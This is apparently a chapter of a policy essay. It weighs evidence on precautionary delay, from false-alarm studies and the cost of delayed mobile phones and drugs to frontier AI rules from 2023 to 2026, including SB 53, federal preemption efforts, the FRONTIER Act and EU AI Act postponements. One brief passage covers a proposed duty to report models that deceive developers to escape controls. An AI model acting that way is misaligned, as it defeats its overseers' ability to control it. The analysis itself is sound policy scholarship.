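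Several of the report's twelve lessons concern delay. Governments should pay for long-term monitoring, compare a technology with other ways of meeting the same need, and avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting once there are reasonable grounds for concern. The proof they require should depend on the size of the possible harm, the benefits, the alternatives and the consequences of being wrong in either direction.

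The agency's director added in the preface that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. If he was right, further research would not have ended many of the delays.

The European Environment Agency's second volume, published in 2013, added twenty cases, including leaded petrol, and many of them pointed to similar lessons. Its chapter *Science for precautionary decision-making* recommends that researchers study poorly understood dangers instead of repeating earlier studies to verify their results. That would speed up warnings but also let more mistaken ones through. In 1998, a study of twelve children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, and it took several large follow-up studies to show that there was none.

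The bigger weakness is the agency's choice of cases, since the hazards in its 2001 report had all turned out to be real. The editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. The report is therefore good evidence about how governments come to ignore true warnings, but it can't show what share of warnings are true. The agency itself accepts that "over-precaution can also be expensive".

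### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The 2013 volume addressed this gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Hansen and Tickner searched books, articles and websites for claims that a government had regulated a harmless activity, and interviewed experts. They found 88 alleged cases.

To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A regulator must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must show with "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. They took that phrase from the UN climate panel, which uses it for a probability of at least 67 per cent. Adding up their verdicts on the individual cases gives these totals:

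| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No regulation followed | 11 | Vaccines and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Only two of the four false alarms, food irradiation and saccharin, involved restrictions on a product. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that doesn't seem to affect people. Deferral worked in this case. When American regulators proposed a ban in 1977, Congress blocked it to allow more study, required a warning label in the meantime, and kept extending the arrangement. It dropped the label in 2000.

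In the other two cases, the government overreacted with measures other than regulation. In 1971, American officials had farmers plant extra maize for fear of a crop disease that did little damage that year. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. "I would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it," he said later. One scientific adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus spread. The advisory committee never properly discussed this, partly because the official in charge thought distribution would take too long. The epidemic never came, and about 40 million people were vaccinated before doctors noticed that the vaccine seemed to be causing a rare nerve disease.

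Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between". In an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner also say that concern about false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution.

The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that the criteria can count a risk as "real" when nobody has demonstrated harm. For example, he says the study treats deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proof of cause.

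Hansen and Tickner also identify false alarms by whether a risk existed, not by whether the rule was worth its cost. A regulation that cost billions and prevented one death would not count as a false alarm. They acknowledge that people could reasonably define the term differently, and say that whether a rule is excessive is too subjective to settle in this way. That may be so, but most critics of precaution are complaining about excessive rules.

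The share of false alarms depends even more on the 32 unsettled cases. Excluding the 24 cases in the three middle categories (no regulation, part of the risk, one risk for another) leaves 64, of which 28 were real risks and four were false alarms. False alarms would make up 6 per cent of the 64 if all the unsettled risks proved real, and 56 per cent if all proved imaginary.

Later evidence has made some of these warnings look weaker and others stronger. The EU in effect stopped approving genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, but in 2016 the US National Academies found no evidence that those then on the market were riskier to eat than conventional crops. The study lists health problems from Teflon as unsettled. In 2023, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified a chemical once used to make Teflon as a human carcinogen.

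The 88 cases came largely from people campaigning against regulation. More than a quarter appear in a catalogue of "unfounded health scares" from ACSH, an American group that criticises what it regards as exaggerated health fears. According to ACSH's *Facts Versus Fears*, the group's own scientific advisers nominated the entries. Such a list will contain weak examples, and it will miss any product that disappeared before anyone complained. The low count of false alarms is therefore good evidence that critics of precaution have often chosen their examples badly, but much weaker evidence that regulators seldom overreact.

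### A less selective count

A better sample comes from Edward Lawless's 1977 collection of public controversies about technology, which he compiled before the answers were known. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University later took 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971 from the collection and checked them against what scientists had learned since. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, reports that 18 were valid and 13 were not.

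About 58 per cent of the warnings were right. If governments had restricted all 31 products at once, they would have prevented 18 harms and lost 13 harmless products. The policy would have been worthwhile if the average harm prevented, minus the benefits of the harmful product, was at least 72 per cent as large as the average loss from a needless restriction (13 ÷ 18). For a hazard like asbestos, the harm prevented would surely have been far above that threshold. For a food colouring that few people would miss, the loss from a needless ban is small.

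Mazur also found that warnings that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings that came during a run of other health scares were right less often. The amount of press coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was right.

Lawless's list is also biased, because it includes only warnings that became public controversies. Thirty-one cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the verdicts are debatable. For example, *Resources* treats the 1959 scare about weedkiller on cranberries as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner class it as unsettled.

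### The wait for mobile phones

These counts don't measure the cost of a needless delay. The best-known attempt to estimate it is Hausman's *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997). He argues that mobile phone technology was ready by the early 1970s, but the first American service opened only in late 1983. In between, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could not decide whether to give all, part or none of the market to AT&T, which had invented the system.

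Hausman treats an unavailable product as one priced so high that nobody buys it. The benefit of introducing it is the total difference between the most that customers would pay and what they do pay. He estimated this from prices and subscriber numbers in the thirty largest American markets between 1989 and 1993. A 1 per cent higher price was associated with about 0.5 per cent fewer subscribers.

If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the yearly benefit is

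benefit = spending ÷ (2 × 0.5).

Customers were spending about $24 billion a year, so they gained roughly $24 billion in value beyond what they paid. If demand follows a curve rather than a straight line, the benefit is nearly $50 billion, because a curve implies that some people would pay enormous sums. This sensitivity to the shape of demand is a serious weakness, since nobody has ever observed what people do at those prices.

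To value the delay, he imagined that Americans in 1983 had already had mobile phones for ten years. Assuming prices 50 per cent above the 1994 level, he estimated the loss in 1983 at $33.5 billion in 1994 dollars, or $16.7 billion if only half as many people had wanted a phone. He estimated that the whole delay lasted seven to ten years and caused a loss of close to $100 billion.

When the paper came out, the economist Ariel Pakes doubted its statistical method but found the lower figures believable, and thought them large enough to justify examining the FCC closely. Gregory Rosston, an economist who worked at the FCC, was more critical. He pointed out that the FCC's plans in the mid-1970s would have given each area a single operator, so an earlier start might have meant a monopoly. Handsets cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 by 1991, so a 50 per cent price difference looks far too small.

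The length of the delay is doubtful too. The first commercial networks abroad opened in Japan in 1979 and Scandinavia in 1981, only two to four years before Chicago's. Other regulators may also have been slow, but a ten-year delay is plausible only if there would have been a large market for mobile phones before cheap microprocessors existed. The loss was probably well below $100 billion, though it could still have been many billions.

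The FCC was deciding who should get the business, not studying a danger, but the case shows that people can fail to notice a large loss when they have never had the product. In 1981 the FCC also refused to let AT&T offer voicemail in the form it wanted, fearing that customers' ordinary phone bills would subsidise it. Court restrictions followed, and local phone companies did not launch the service until 1990. Hausman estimates that voicemail was worth between about $0.5 billion and $2.1 billion a year to customers, and says regulators never compared the loss from the delay with the harm they feared.

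### Waiting for safety evidence

New medicines are a closer match for restrictive deferral, because regulators keep each one off the market until they have reviewed its safety tests. In 1992, the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and the agency began working to deadlines. Reviews became much faster, which made it possible to measure part of the harm caused by the earlier delays.

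*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Tomas Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that this quicker access was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It put the extreme upper limit of the harm at about 56,000 years of life, based on drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons.

The benefit is less certain than it sounds because the researchers did not count patients who lived longer. They estimated the benefit in money from what people paid for the drugs, then converted that sum into years of life. In the same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, which suggests that some reviewers were rushing. The FDA disputed the data, and Carpenter's team corrected some figures but stood by the main finding.

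Philipson's estimate, even if it is right, covers only the time officials took to review finished tests. It is a strong argument against leaving applications in a queue, where nobody learns anything, but not against requiring the tests. The last nineteen months of the 2014 pause in pathogen research were also a wait in which nobody learned anything.

Safety concerns halted food irradiation, one of the four accepted false alarms. The treatment uses radiation to kill insects and bacteria. American regulators approved it for wheat, potatoes and canned bacon in 1963, then withdrew approval for bacon in 1968 because animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They approved almost nothing more until about 1983, two years after a World Health Organization review found the method safe at ordinary doses. Hansen and Tickner consider the 1968 decision reasonable given the evidence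 at the time.

The US Department of Agriculture later estimated that the benefits of irradiation would be 2.2 to 2.8 times the costs, and that treating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year, or up to $750 million over fifteen years. But many shoppers avoided irradiated food even after regulators approved it, so most of these savings would probably not have occurred. Cleaner farms and slaughterhouses could also have prevented some of the same illnesses.

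The halt also produced little useful research for its length. The FDA reviewed more than 400 toxicity studies available by 1982 and found only five good enough to support the method's safety on their own.

### What people forget

Warnings can be right or wrong, and governments can heed or ignore them. Only one of the four combinations reliably leaves a record.

| | The warning was right | The warning was wrong |
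|---|---|---|
| The government restricted the product | Harm avoided, which is hard to prove | A useful product arrives late or never |
| The government did not | A disaster, with victims and inquiries | Nothing happens, and people forget |

Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings, of which 20 are right, and governments act on half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. Governments then ignore ten true warnings, and disasters follow. They also ignore forty false warnings, without harm. A historian who starts from the disasters will find only ignored warnings that were right, although four out of five of all warnings were wrong. The ten true warnings that governments heeded are also easy to mistake for false ones, because the harm never came and the rule may look like an overreaction.

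The 2001 *Late lessons* preface argues, much as Parson does, that the costs of prevention are more tangible than the costs of inaction. But for a product that doesn't exist yet, the costs of prevention are the less tangible of the two.

*Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* is a rare attempt to count the products that regulation keeps off the market. It compares the services an Indiana phone company introduced under strict price regulation with those it introduced under a lighter system. The company created services three times as fast under the lighter rules, and approval delays nearly disappeared. The paper's model predicts that the company would have introduced twelve times as many services if the lighter rules had applied throughout. These counts don't measure the value of the missing services, many of which may have been trivial.

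Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, bases a general argument on these invisible losses in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He thinks governments should let people try new technologies by default and deal with problems as they arise, through courts, competition, education and, if necessary, narrow rules. He argues that basing policy on worst-case scenarios prevents society from discovering the best outcomes. He accepts restrictions in advance where the threat is immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

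Thierer's argument is strongest for products that are easy to withdraw, since their users reveal faults that no committee would have predicted. It is weakest when harm is slow to appear. His test would not have justified restricting CFCs in 1974, because the expected damage was decades away. His approach also depends on courts and regulators being able to act later, which may not be possible once a technology is entrenched.

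Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has looked for other forgotten cases, in which people delayed or abandoned a technology. For example, most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered never produced a bomb, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons. He also lists cases like that of English investors, who neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they believed in a parliamentary ban that did not exist.

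Maas argues that historians undercount restraint because a weapon that is built gets more attention than one that never is. He also warns that motives are hard to separate. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for instance, were both dangerous and very expensive, so their cancellation is only partly evidence of caution. His collection shows that restraint happens, but because it includes many weapons and failed state projects, it can't show what society loses when a government halts a promising civilian technology.

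### What a fair sample would require

A fair study would have to choose its cases before anyone knew how they ended. Researchers could take every hazard that one agency or scientific journal reported over a fixed period, whether or not it became famous. They would also need to include products that never reached the market, which they could trace through patents, licence applications and abandoned trials.

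Researchers would have to wait a long time before judging whether early warnings were right, because asbestos and CFCs both looked safe for decades. The people assessing whether each risk was real should not know what the government had decided, and they should give a probability where the evidence is unsettled. Other researchers would estimate the harms and lost benefits in the same units, including the effects of any substitutes. Where countries made different decisions about the same product, researchers could compare the results instead of guessing what would have happened under a different decision.

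Even a random sample of technologies would reveal little about rare catastrophes. If one technology in a hundred leads to disaster, a sample of 31 has a 73 per cent chance of including no disasters.

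## Postponed rules for frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

People use the word "delay" for three policies on frontier AI that have been proposed or adopted since 2023. Campaigners have asked for a halt on development, which would stop companies from training or releasing models. The US Congress has considered a halt on state rule-making, which would stop states from passing or enforcing AI laws. The European Union has moved back the start date of part of its AI law, which leaves the law in place but gives companies longer before they must obey that part. Much of the waiting has happened simply because legislatures did not pass the bills in front of them.

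### The request for a six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They argued that companies were racing to build systems that not even their builders could understand or reliably control. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would agree on shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The signatories wanted governments to impose the pause if the companies would not stop voluntarily.

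More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company paused, and no government imposed a halt. The scientists who signed the Berg letter of 1974 were stopping their own experiments, but few of the 2023 signatories controlled a large training run. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier that month and would soon control one.

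The proposal was a narrow restrictive deferral, because existing models would have stayed in use. The pause itself probably would not have produced much evidence. Experts can write safety protocols while training continues, so the pause would mainly have given them more time before the next generation of models arrived.

### California's veto and the law that followed

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, report incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire outside auditors every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

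Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, so it could miss small but dangerous systems and give the public false confidence. He also wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading, and he asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help develop them. Technology companies and several members of Congress had lobbied hard against the bill, so his wish for evidence may not fully explain the veto.

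The experts published their final report in June 2025. They recommended more transparency, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Newsom signed SB 53, which includes much of what they recommended, exactly one year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a think tank's comparison of state and federal proposals, published by the Future of Privacy Forum.

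This was a permissive deferral with a named study, and it ended soon after the study did. California got its rules a year later and without some of the stronger parts of SB 1047, including the yearly audits. Other states have since built on SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, SB 315, shorten the time for reporting an incident to 72 hours. The Illinois bill, which was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, also requires outside audits.

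### Attempts to stop the states

In May 2025, while California was writing SB 53, Republicans in the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Supporters argued that differing state rules would slow American companies and help China.

This was a very broad halt on rule-making. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, states could not have enforced laws that restricted AI systems, but could have kept laws that made AI easier to use. The bill did not replace the state rules with a federal safety standard or order a study of the risks. Negotiators tried cutting the ten years to five, but in July 2025 the Senate removed the whole provision by 99 votes to 1.

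By November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass a similar measure (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When that effort also stalled, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked officials to draft a law for Congress, with exceptions for certain subjects, including child safety.

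A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 took effect as planned in January 2026. But the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding can discourage states from passing more laws. The order required the Commerce Department to study how state laws might burden companies, but did not require it to examine the harms those laws were meant to prevent.

In March 2026 the White House published the framework it wanted Congress to enact. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework would stop states from regulating AI development, which the administration called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States could still enforce general laws against fraud, protect children and decide how their own agencies used AI.

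### Preemption in exchange for audits

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. According to the research institute LawAI, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to back the bill. Two days before the draft came out, Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models.

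The draft, called the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the federal government and hire licensed auditors. The auditors would have checked whether a company was obeying the law and doing enough to prevent catastrophes, such as an event that killed or injured more than 50 people.

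The first audit would have come within a year of enactment, with another every six months. Each large developer would have had four audits before the preemption of state rules ended, and a fifth due at about that time. Congress would have had the results of several audits to read before deciding whether to renew the preemption. However, it repeatedly extended the internet tax moratorium, which also had an end date.

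The draft would have removed some existing sources of information. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office listing the laws that the draft would override, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The office said that the draft would "federalize" the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

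Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake" because states could no longer go further than Congress. That objection is strongest for harms the federal law doesn't mention. The draft left states free to regulate how people use AI, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the line between use and development is often unclear. For example, a state law on chatbots might require a company to change how it trains them.

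Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Obernolte's office describes it as part of the same framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), but its text differs from the June draft in several important ways (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| | June draft | July bill |
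|---|---|---|
| State rules it would block | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | New duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
| End of the block | After three years | No date in the preemption section |
| Audits of large developers | Every six months | Every year, with further assessments for the very largest |
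| Must developers report a model that deceives them to escape controls? | No | Yes, if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe |

The added duty to report deception is an improvement, since signs that a company is losing control of a model may appear well before anyone gets hurt. Because the preemption has no end date, states could regain their powers only if Congress voted to restore them or a court struck the provision down.

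The July bill would mostly regulate AI rather than defer regulation, because it would replace state rules with federal ones. But state rules could end before the federal ones take full effect. The preemption section has no delayed start, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and complete their first audits. The bill would block state laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and courts might have to decide whether that includes laws already in force, such as SB 53.

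The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers later learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

### A power to halt a single model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company if the secretary made a preliminary decision that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This suspension could last up to 45 days. To continue it, the secretary would have to make a full written finding. The final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at the time.

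Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the company could ask for a hearing. These limits are meant to keep a temporary halt from becoming permanent, which is the danger in the worked example. The 2014 and 2025 pauses on pathogen research had no end date, and both outlasted the studies or deadlines that were supposed to end them.

No federal official, including the president, could use any other existing law to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised bans but leave the government with few alternatives if the secretary were unwilling to act.

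### Congress runs out of time

The House sent the bill to committee on the day Obernolte introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it there in September. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, published that month, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing than before to regulate AI development but saw no quick route to a law. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that, by the end of September, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a weak one about AI's effect on electricity bills.

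This delay had no official reason, study or end date. It was a permissive deferral by default, though states could still legislate because Congress had not barred them.

Democrats won the November elections and will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the result could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

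The new majority will also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the threat of a veto favours a light law on the main concerns. The threat could equally result in no law, since an override takes two-thirds of both chambers.

### The EU changes its start dates

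The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and planned to apply it in stages. Many of its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, including AI that employers use to choose job applicants and AI safety components in products such as lifts. Companies must manage the risks of these systems, keep records and arrange human oversight.

The European Commission proposed postponing these duties in November 2025. The European Parliament agreed in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The new regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the duties was due to apply.

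| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules, and starting on time would have been more expensive than legislators had expected. None of these reasons reflects new doubt about whether the systems could cause harm. The EU's unfinished preparations are a good reason for a short delay, but further research on AI could not complete them.

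The Commission had suggested linking the rules' start to the availability of the standards, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but if the standards are late again, the same argument for postponement will apply again.

The delay also exempts more products. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that is on the market before the start date unless its design changes significantly. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting these duties, while a competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 must comply. The original timetable set the cut-off at August 2026. Developers update software often, so many exempt systems will probably lose the exemption soon, but the rule gives companies a reason to avoid major redesigns. Systems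 meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The delay to the EU's AI Act has a limited effect on frontier AI. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the delay does not suspend the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties began in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery reports that the EU's AI Office still received its full enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

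The same regulation also added restrictions. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems meant for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Systems that could foreseeably produce such material need reasonable safeguards.

The postponement will directly reduce what regulators learn because it also delays "regulatory sandboxes", supervised programmes in which companies try out AI systems with advice from officials. Member states were supposed to set these up by August 2026 but now have until August 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Regulators could have used the sandboxes to see how the high-risk rules worked in practice while those rules were postponed.

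### Britain and China

British governments have preferred study to legislation for a decade. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the policy to 2016, when a parliamentary committee called for careful scrutiny of AI but decided that research should come before rules. In 2022, ministers asked existing regulators to deal with particular uses of AI with a light touch. After ChatGPT appeared, the government created an AI Safety Institute to study the most advanced models, but did not regulate their development.

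The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but a year later it had not introduced a bill. In June 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the legislation by at least another year so that they could write a broader bill that also covered copyright.

Britain did far more than most governments to study AI while it delayed legislation. Its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, employs technical staff who test frontier models, often before release. But ministers have not said what the institute would have to find before they legislated, and tying the safety rules to a dispute over copyright made them harder to pass. Ritchie and colleagues propose a regulator with flexible, principles-based powers over the most advanced development, which would let the government begin regulating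 before it had settled every detail.

China has deferred a general AI law while regulating particular services. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and data, and many must pass a security assessment. The cabinet listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but did not send a draft to the legislature.

### What governments learn while they wait

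Whether a delay produces evidence depends mostly on the duties that accompany it.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Evidence it gives officials |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Incident reports and companies' assessments of risk |
| US reviews of new models | Voluntary | Test results from companies that take part |
| British AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Test results from companies that give it access |
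| EU duties on general-purpose models | In force | Incident reports and safety evaluations |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | Incident reports and yearly audits |
| EU delay for high-risk systems | In force | None |
| Ten-year bar on state AI laws | Removed by the Senate in 2025 | None, and it would have blocked state reporting laws |

Incident reports can reveal patterns that no single company would see. However, a developer can report only what it notices, and it has an obvious reason to interpret borderline cases in its own favour. Audits help with both problems if the auditors can see internal records. The FRONTIER Act would bar auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and government accountants would report every year on whether the licensed organisations assessing the largest developers were independent enough. The companies would still choose and pay their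 own auditors, so the auditors would remain under some pressure to be lenient.

A published safety framework is weaker evidence because it describes what a company intends to do, like the privacy notices that most busy websites had posted by 2000. Someone has to check whether the company follows through. Voluntary testing is better because officials can examine the model themselves, but a company can withdraw when the results are likely to be embarrassing.

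In the worked example, evidence is valuable only if someone can act on it. Under SB 53, California will learn about serious incidents and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not let it suspend a dangerous model. The voluntary reviews inform American and British officials but do not let them suspend a model either. The EU's AI Office can both investigate developers of general-purpose models and tell them to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine them if they refuse.

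## The arguments over waiting on frontier AI

People who want governments to wait before regulating frontier AI make four main claims: that nobody understands the risks well enough to design rules for them, that early rules would soon be obsolete or would protect the largest companies, that governments can add rules later, and that slowing American companies would let China take the lead. They disagree about much else. The Cato Institute opposes most regulation of technology, while some academics who also favor waiting want AI companies to disclose far more than they do now.

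### Risks that nobody can measure

Five days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, seventeen AI researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risk it addresses, because a law passed without such evidence could do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. For example, a law against a chatbot would prevent little harm if the chatbot only repeated instructions for a poison that anyone can find online.

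They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible discoveries, such as a dangerous capability or a proven harm, with responses. The deferral would be easier to trust because the blueprint would list the findings that should end it. But they left writing the blueprint to future meetings.

Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can work out the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI forecasters have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, so their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They think governments should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

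Uncertainty about the probabilities isn't a reason to wait either. In the worked example, a ten-point change in the odds that a technology was good could reverse the decision, and anyone who calls waiting the safer choice is also guessing at those odds. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that policymakers should prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, whichever side is right, an approach they call resilience. Their examples in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, include screening DNA orders and helping hospitals and power grid operators find flaws in their software.

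Resilience is a good answer to misuse that a society can survive and learn from, but a weaker one to an unrecoverable failure, which many people asking for strict limits fear. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, which needs money from Congress and cooperation between agencies. A government would have neither protection if it put off strict rules in favour of resilience and then didn't fund it.

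### Rules that age badly

The legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, compare passing detailed AI statutes now to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake". Companies build their business around a law, which gives some of them a reason to defend it. California's flammability rule for furniture, for example, effectively became a national standard and spread potentially toxic flame retardants across the country.

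Dickinson and Frazier also criticise laws that apply above a set amount of computing power. They expected many ordinary models to cross the thresholds soon, extending rules meant for a few giants to everyone. But thresholds can also miss powerful models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Those models would therefore fall below the threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

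This is good evidence that early rules can become obsolete, though it supports a threshold that officials can update more than having no law. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European experts, who broadly agreed that a law's durability depends more on enforcement than on its technical details. Very few of the experts came from industry. Even excellent enforcement also can't help if the law's definition leaves out the dangerous model.

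Critics of AI regulation worry that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance while start-ups can't. The Cato Institute's *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill the World's Next Tech Revolution* adds that incumbents may lobby for rules for this reason. This is a serious objection to rules that cover every company, but a less convincing one to laws like SB 53, which put most of their duties on the largest developers. Cato thinks rules based on model size or computing power also favour incumbents, but a newcomer with a more efficient method would probably fall below the threshold. A growing company could still face a sudden jump in costs when it crossed the threshold, which is a good reason to phase duties in.

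Some legal scholars would leave more to the courts. Dickinson and Frazier's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends "doing less" and having judges adapt general principles to new facts. Courts can handle a defamatory chatbot or a crash this way, but they usually act after someone has been hurt, and a lawsuit is little use after a catastrophe. Dickinson and Frazier do accept temporary, narrow statutes for new systemic risks.

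### The race with China

Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, opposes a proposed moratorium on building data centres. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation* (2026), he argues that slowing innovation "will ensure that China writes the rules for the next century".

The argument has some force against a halt that only the United States observes. In September 2026, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Chinese companies could keep working toward it unless China agreed to a similar ban. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill as a plan for comprehensive government control of advanced computing.

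The argument is much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which takes staff time but hardly slows training. China also regulates its own AI services. Supporters of waiting can reply that small duties add up, especially if fifty states write different ones. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) suggests that a federal AI law could be good for consumers and industry if it replaces state laws.

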